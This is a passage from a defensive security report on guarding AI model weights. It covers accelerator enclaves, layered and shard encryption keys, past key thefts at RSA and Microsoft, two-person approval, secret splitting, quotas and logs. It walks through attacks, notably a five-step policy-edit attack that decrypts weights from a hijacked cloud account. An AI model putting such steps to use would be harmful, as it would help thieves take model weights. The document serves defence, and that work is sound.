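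An owner can avoid that slowdown by fitting the model into one server. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so eight of them can hold a one-terabyte model, with about 58 GB left on each for the data of current conversations. But each accelerator would then hold an eighth of the model, and a thief who broke into the server would get all of it. A single Rubin accelerator has 288 GB, enough for more than a quarter of the model. As accelerators get larger, owners will have more reason to concentrate the weights in fewer machines for speed and cost, even though small shards limit the damage from a theft.

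### What the SL5 draft asks of an accelerator

The first version of the SL5 standard, from March 2026, treats the accelerator as a separate security domain that does not have to trust its host. Data should arrive encrypted from its origin. The accelerator should block the host's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and encrypt the results before restoring that access.

This table compares the main requirements with NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators.

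| The SL5 draft asks for | Blackwell |
|---|---|
| Keys in a component that the host cannot read | Largely met: a factory-set identity key that software, firmware and the host never see |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | Depends on the TEE in the host's processor |
| Encryption on links between accelerators | Yes, for up to eight in one virtual machine |
| Firmware signed by the manufacturer | Yes |
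| Signatures on every program the accelerator runs | Depends on the TEE in the host's processor |
| Protection against composition attacks | None |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Physical attacks excluded, or only basic ones covered |

The last requirement is the furthest from current products. An HSM protects a slow processor and a small amount of memory inside a case that can detect drilling. Thiergart and colleagues want similar protection around the accelerator's computing cores and all the memory that holds weights, with erasure as one possible response to an attack. These parts are much harder to seal in because they produce a great deal of heat and need thousands of fast connections.

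The draft also calls for accelerators to authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the host to identify them. In the four-site example, this would stop a compromised host from adding a machine of its own to a group of 128 and collecting whatever the others sent it.

Owners cannot add most of these features themselves. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers need years to develop new hardware protection, so a laboratory that wants it has to influence the design early. For now, buyers can test the existing protections, and the draft recommends checking a sample of new accelerators to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestations are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

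### Designs closer to a cipher device

With Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the owner does not have to trust the host's processor. Thiergart and colleagues cite it as one of two promising answers to the gaps in current accelerators. The accelerator isolates its own memory, and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks as well as to the software. This addresses both the dependence on the host and composition attacks. Such a chip would allow the single-TEE design that the four-site layout assumes.

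Another approach would be to leave the weights encrypted in HBM and decrypt each piece only when it reaches the small memory on the processor chip. Someone who probed the HBM would then find only ciphertext. The accelerator would have to keep the weight key for as long as the model ran, but zeroizing that key would immediately make the weights in HBM unreadable, just as zeroizing the keys in a captured radio disables it. Enforcing a key lease would then no longer depend on the accelerator clearing gigabytes of memory.

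This would not protect the weights from a malicious program running on the accelerator. At Rubin's top speed, an 8 GB shard passes through the chip in less than half a millisecond, so a program that can read each piece as it arrives would soon have the whole shard.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes changing the whole data centre instead. It describes buildings that are designed to meet SL5 and only run finished models. They divide the system into strictly separate parts joined by data diodes, which physically carry data in only one direction. RAND wants engineers to leave out every feature the job does not need and to prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as intended.

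RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, but now believes that builders could achieve it with proven technology if they accept fixed software, few outside connections and tight limits on who can enter. Much the same restrictions make a cipher device easier to protect. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, but says the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses. A company that updates its model every few weeks and serves millions of people over the internet would struggle to operate under them.

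A diode on the incoming side lets prompts in and nothing out. The answers still have to leave by another path, so the owner would also need to limit how much data that path can carry. RAND recommends detailed design and a prototype as the next step, so the claim that existing technology is enough has not yet been tested against a real attack.

### Are layered keys pointless once the weights are in the clear?

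A sceptic could argue that key management protects the wrong thing, because the weights are unencrypted in thousands of accelerators and a capable thief will attack a running machine instead of the keys. Gu and colleagues' finding that a compromised virtual machine undermines the accelerator's protection seems to support this.

A similar argument would apply to a field telephone, which also has to hold a usable key while in use. The military still used layered keys because they controlled what each theft was worth. Layered keys are also useful for model weights in two ways.

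Layered encryption keys make stolen disks, backup tapes and drives in transit useless on their own. To get the unencrypted weights, a thief has to attack a machine while it is running, in a building where the owner can concentrate guards, monitoring and limits on outgoing data.

The layers also limit how many machines can ever expose a given part of the model. The four-site example has 2,048 servers, each with eight accelerators. Suppose that, over a year, each server has an independent 1% chance of falling to the same patient thief. If every server had a key to the whole model, the thief would almost certainly get it. With shard keys, the thief has to break into at least one server for each of the 16 groups of eight shards. Each group runs on 128 servers across the four sites, so the chance of getting all 16 is

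(1 − 0.99<sup>128</sup>)<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.6%

If the owner used only one site, each group would run on 32 servers, and the chance would fall to about one in a billion. Every extra machine that receives a key gives the thief another opportunity, so the owner should release keys only to machines that need them.

The calculation is weakest in assuming independence, because all the servers run the same software on the same chips. If there is a 1% chance that somebody finds a flaw that opens all of them, the risk to the whole model is at least 1%, however finely the owner divides the keys. A state agency with a stock of undisclosed software flaws is likely to attack this way. The owner could run different software at different sites, but an attacker would still need to breach only one site that holds a complete copy.

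Shard keys also do nothing to limit the damage from a break-in when one server holds the entire model, as a server with eight B200s can. They still protect the weights in storage and during shipment.

The defence is weakest on a customer's premises, where the customer holds both the encrypted files and the running accelerators. Layered keys can still keep the model from a burglar and from the customer's staff who handle only disks. To protect the model from the customer itself, the model's owner has to rely on the accelerator's resistance to tampering, which NVIDIA does not promise.

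The layers also do not protect against someone who can order the key service to approve a machine of their choice. The owner's system will send that person the keys, so they do not have to open a chip or find a flaw in its software.

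## Protecting the authority that issues the keys

Layered keys concentrate the risk in the few people and machines at the top of the key hierarchy. In the four-site example, anyone who can send commands to the owner's online HSM can obtain the whole model, because the HSM holds the release KEK and the four site KEKs.

### Two thefts from central key holders

RSA Security sold SecurID tokens, small devices that show a changing code for logging in to a network. In March 2011, RSA disclosed that attackers had got in with a phishing e-mail, according to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*. RSA would not say what they had taken. A US government inquiry later reported that they stole secret keys used to generate the codes, for a product with tens of millions of users.

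In May, intruders got past SecurID at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which then replaced 45,000 tokens, as Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* reports. RSA's parent company, EMC, spent $66 million replacing tokens and monitoring transactions for its customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*.

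RSA's customers could not have prevented the theft, because RSA also held their secrets. The four-site layout avoids a central list of device keys by having each accelerator generate its own key. But the accelerator's identity still depends on a secret that the manufacturer burned into the chip, so the owner should ask whether the manufacturer keeps a copy.

The second theft was of a key that Microsoft used to sign tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China used the stolen key to forge tokens and read e-mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the government inquiry that also described the RSA theft, describes how the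 intrusion happened.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them after a manual change caused a major outage in 2021. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key. When the inquiry ended, Microsoft still did not know, because it lacked the necessary logs.

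Regularly replacing the signing key would have helped Microsoft, although regular replacement does little for a weight key. Microsoft's servers check every token, so they can reject one signed with a retired key. A model's owner should likewise regularly replace the keys that sign approvals, such as the list of programs allowed to receive weight keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends automatic replacement, for example every month. This also avoids the manual work that led to Microsoft's outage.

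A model owner might also lack the chance Microsoft had to detect the theft. The group had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, and the State Department noticed unusual access in its mail logs. A thief who decrypts a stolen model on their own computer leaves no such trace.

According to *Securing our future* (2025), Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys into HSMs, with automatic key replacement. It has also moved one signing service into confidential virtual machines.

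### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service, which holds the KEK.

| Location | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Often has built-in support for checking attestations | Someone who takes over the owner's account, or the provider, can decrypt the model |
| A separate machine belonging to the owner | The cloud provider cannot change its rules | The owner has to build it securely, check attestations correctly and protect an outside connection |
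| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE, and requests need no outside connection | The owner still has to build it, and the key may be lost when the TEE restarts |

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but the provider may then hold both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. Some providers restrict their own staff's access. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its operators cannot access customers' data on them, and an outside security firm reviewed that claim. Such restrictions do not help if an attacker takes over the account of the weights' owner.

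If the owner uses a separate machine, an attacker who controls only the cloud account cannot edit the access policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, but the machine also has administrators, and an attacker who takes over one of their accounts may be able to change its rules in the same way.

The four-site layout mostly follows this second approach, with HSMs at the sites as well as at the owner's premises. A site HSM on a customer's premises is the weak point. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the owner can no longer be sure of secrecy if another party controls the key service and only software rules restrain that party. An HSM adds physical protection, but RAND notes that skilled state attackers can get into such devices by drilling, freezing or probing them, or by using acid.

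### Decrypting a model by editing a policy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which an attacker takes over the administrator's account of a model owner who uses Amazon's cloud. Applied to a model with wrapped weight keys, the attack would go as follows:

1. The attacker looks through the account's storage and finds the encrypted weights and wrapped weight keys.
2. The attacker finds out which KEK in Amazon's key service protects them.
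3. The attacker edits that KEK's access policy to add their own account to those allowed to decrypt.
4. The attacker sends the wrapped weight keys to the service, which unwraps them and returns them.
5. The attacker downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them.

The attacker never sees the KEK. An HSM would not prevent this attack, because the KEK stays inside it and the HSM only carries out a permitted request. In the four-site example, 128 such requests would open one site's copy of the model. Keeping keys in an HSM, as *Deploying AI Systems Securely* advises, is therefore necessary but not enough.

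Anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model, even if the policy names only approved machines. When owners count the people with access to the weights, they should include everyone who can change the policy, everyone who can give somebody else that right, and everyone who can reset those people's passwords.

The owner can make the attack harder by storing the encrypted weights and the KEK under separate accounts with different administrators. The key service could also wait a day before applying any policy change and alert several people in the meantime. The most direct remedy is to require at least two people to change the policy.

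### Approval by two people

The US National Security Agency (NSA) began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data and high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked its documents in 2013. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the change, drawing on an interview with Anne Neuberger, the agency's chief risk officer at the time.

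A key authority should require two approvals for:

- adding a program to the approved list or an accelerator to the register
- restoring or exporting a KEK
- raising a limit on how many keys the service releases
- turning off logging
- changing who can approve any of these

The HSM itself should enforce the rule. Suppose two managers click "approve" on an internal website, which then sends a single command to the HSM. An attacker who controls the website can send that command without either manager. If each manager instead signs the request with a separate hardware key, and the HSM checks both signatures, the attacker must obtain both keys or trick both managers. The managers should read the request on a device that the website's administrators do not control, so they know what they are signing.

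Requiring two approvals does not protect the keys if both approvers are corrupt. RAND describes how intelligence services bribe staff, threaten their families, or train their own agents to apply for sensitive jobs. A recruiter can also pretend to represent a cause the employee already supports. An intelligence service could recruit both approvers this way without either knowing about the other. Choosing approvers from different teams and varying the pairs reduces this risk.

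### Splitting the root key among five people

The owner rarely needs the root key, so it makes sense to split it into shares that several people have to combine. Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979.

Suppose the owner wants any three of five people to be able to recover the root key. For illustration, let the root key be the number 42. The HSM picks two random numbers, here 7 and 3, and calculates

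*f*(*x*) = 42 + 7*x* + 3*x*²

for *x* = 1 to 5, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The five shares are 52, 68, 90, 21 and 55. The HSM gives one to each person and erases the two random numbers.

Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three people can recover the root key, which is the curve's value at *x* = 0. For the first three people, the calculation is

3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

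Two people who combine their shares learn nothing about the root key, because for every possible root key from 0 to 96, exactly one such curve passes through their two points. A real 256-bit key works the same way with much larger numbers.

Requiring more people makes theft harder but delays more likely. The table assumes, for illustration, that a thief has an independent 5% chance of obtaining each share in a year, and that each person is unreachable 10% of the time.

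| People required | Chance that a thief gets enough shares | Chance that too few people are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five shares is reasonable for a root key that the owner can usually wait a day to use. But if all five people keep their shares in the same office safe, one burglar can take them all.

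The three people should enter their shares directly into the offline HSM. If they combine the shares on a laptop, anyone who has tampered with the laptop gets the complete root key. Splitting the root key does not protect the release KEK in the online HSM, so the owner needs two-person approval there as well.

### Keys that never leave the TEE

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's rule for SL4 and SL5, under which the key never exists outside the TEE, effectively requires the key service to run there too. Running it there can prevent the policy-edit attack, because an administrator cannot get the key by changing a setting if the program in the TEE has no function for releasing it.

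Building such a service is difficult because a TEE often loses its secrets when it stops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that some TEEs based on virtual machines have neither permanent storage nor a confidential source of random numbers that would produce the same key again after a restart. A developer can keep the program running and hold the key in its encrypted memory, but a power cut would erase the key and make the encrypted weights unreadable.

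The owner could run several copies of the key service in different buildings. A copy that restarts would attest to the others and receive the key from one of them. The owner would lose the key only if every copy stopped at once, and could then encrypt the model again from another site or from a master copy of the model. However, a master copy outside a TEE would be an easier target than the key.

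Software updates create another problem because a corrected version of the program has a different fingerprint, so the old version needs a rule for deciding whether to give it the key. If one administrator can approve the new version, an attacker who takes over that administrator's account can approve a version that exports the key. If nobody can approve one, the owner cannot repair a flaw without encrypting the model again. Moving the key into the TEE therefore shifts trust from the people who run the key service to the people who approve its software.

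### Keeping the key service offline

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that, for particularly risky models, the owner could keep the key service offline, or "cold", and connect it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. While the service is offline, an attacker who has stolen an administrator's password cannot send it requests.

Large inference services, however, decrypt weights at unpredictable times. The Frankfurt data centre needs a key for a spare accelerator about twice a day, and its scheduler may also start more copies of the model when demand rises. If the key-issuing service connects automatically for every request, an attacker may be able to trigger the connection too. Staff who have to connect it by hand may end up leaving it connected permanently.

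Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not explain how a large site would handle this. The arrangements below are this report's own, worked out for the four-site example.

The simplest option is to keep only the owner's HSM offline. The Frankfurt HSM stays on and supplies keys for routine restarts, while the owner's HSM connects for new releases, quarterly changes of the site KEK and emergencies. This protects models the owner has not yet sent to any site, but not the model already in Frankfurt, because the site's HSM can decrypt all of it.

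For a more dangerous model, the Frankfurt HSM could also stay offline except for an hour each morning. If both of the day's failed accelerators had to wait until the next morning, about one of the 32 copies, or 3% of capacity, would be out of service on average. The owner could avoid most of this loss by keeping an extra copy loaded on 128 more accelerators. When one accelerator fails, the extra copy takes over, and the 127 working accelerators from the stopped copy become spares for the other shards. A second failure that day would reduce capacity only if it hit the same shard, a 1 in 128 chance. The extra copy can also serve a small rise in demand, but it puts the weights on 3% more hardware.

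Key leases would have to last longer, because accelerators could renew them only during the one-hour morning session. A 25-hour lease would last until the end of the next morning's session, and a 49-hour lease would allow for one missed session. With the 49-hour lease, shutting out an accelerator by refusing its renewal could take two days.

A power cut would stop every copy at once, including the extra one. Two authorised people must therefore be on call at all hours to connect the HSM, while the other three sites take over Frankfurt's users. The owner should rehearse this procedure, because managers may abandon it if it often causes long outages, as Microsoft's managers did with manual key changes.

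### Quotas and logs

A quota limits how many keys the service will release in a given time. Frankfurt normally needs about two a day, so the owner might set the limit at 20 a day. An attacker who got a dishonest machine past every other check would need seven days to collect all 128 weight keys, instead of a few seconds. Lease renewals would not count towards the quota, because those accelerators already have their keys.

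After a power cut or during a change of model version, the site needs 4,096 keys within hours, and two people would have to raise the daily quota temporarily. An attacker could wait for this to happen or cause a power cut. The separate limit of 16 shards per server should therefore stay in force while the quota is raised.

The owner can detect wrongly released keys by comparing three records each day: the HSM's log of keys in use, the scheduler's list of accelerators running or holding the model, and the register of approved chips. For example, the HSM's log might show 4,098 keys in use when the scheduler lists only 4,096 accelerators. One extra key might belong to an accelerator that failed the night before and whose lease has not expired. If nobody can explain the other, staff should treat it as a suspected compromise.

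They should also occasionally compare the register with the machines in the building. A chip on the register but not in any rack may be in an attacker's workshop.

Google uses a similar check for logins. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google gives many credentials a unique number and records them in a database, so its servers can reject any it did not issue. Microsoft's servers had no such check and accepted the forged tokens. The key service could give each key release a number and require the accelerator to send that number when renewing the lease.

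Logs are useful only if an attacker cannot alter them and the owner keeps them long enough. For systems that hold important keys, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping logs while the key is in use and for at least two years afterward, and perhaps ten years for the most valuable records. A release KEK that lasts two years would need at least four years of logs. Someone outside the key authority should hold a copy. The State Department discovered the 2023 theft only because it had paid extra for a detailed log of access to its mailboxes.

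### How to judge a key authority

A reviewer can begin by checking how much of the model each person could obtain alone, which should be nothing, and then how much any two people could obtain together. The review has to include people whose job titles have no connection to keys, such as the engineer who maintains the approval website and the contractor who backs up the HSM.

The reviewer should then test the answer. With the owner's permission, a tester receives a real administrator's password and hardware key and tries to obtain a sample weight key by editing a policy, registering a laptop as an accelerator or restoring an old backup. Useful results include whether the tester succeeded, how long it took anyone to notice, and whether investigators could reconstruct the attack from the logs alone, which Microsoft could not have done in 2023.

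### Should a state, a court or a chip maker hold a share?

A government, a court or a hardware maker might also want a say in who receives the weights. Splitting the root key makes it technically easy to give one of them a share, but what they can do depends on how many shares they hold and how many the key requires. In a three-of-five scheme, a government with one share can neither use the root key alone nor stop the other four holders from using it. It would need three shares to block them, and with three it could also recover the key alone. In a four-of-five scheme, two shares are enough to block the others but not to recover the key.

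The best argument for involving a government is that companies may be unable to protect such a valuable secret alone. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough to withstand the most capable states. They suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. A government with a veto could also stop a company from sending a dangerous model to a poorly protected site. But a government can help with vetting and intelligence without holding a share of the root key.

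One argument against letting a government help control the keys is that governments have secretly gained access to other countries' secrets before. RAND cites the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG, which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought and used to read classified information from dozens of countries for decades. Foreign customers might refuse to rely on a model whose keys another state helps to control. A government can also change. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers forced their way into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. Keeping key shares in several countries would make it harder for one government to seize enough of them.

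A court has less need for a share, because it can order the owner to act and punish a refusal. It would also have to guard the share against spies, which courts do not usually do. But if the owner goes bankrupt, a court might need access to keep the model available to a hospital that depends on it, or to ensure the keys are destroyed. The owner could agree with the court in advance on who would carry out such an order.

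The hardware maker is the worst candidate to hold a share of control over the keys. It already certifies the chips and signs their firmware, so it could help a false machine pass attestation. With a share, it would have influence over both the attestation evidence and the keys, and so would a thief who broke into it.

If the owner agrees to let a government veto releases, requiring the government's signature is safer than giving it a share of the root key. The owner's HSM would release a model to a new site only after checking both the owner's and the government's signatures. The government could then block a release without being able to decrypt anything. Changing the HSM's rule must also require the government's signature, or the owner could remove the veto. The veto would not cover the master copy, which the owner could still send elsewhere without using the HSM.
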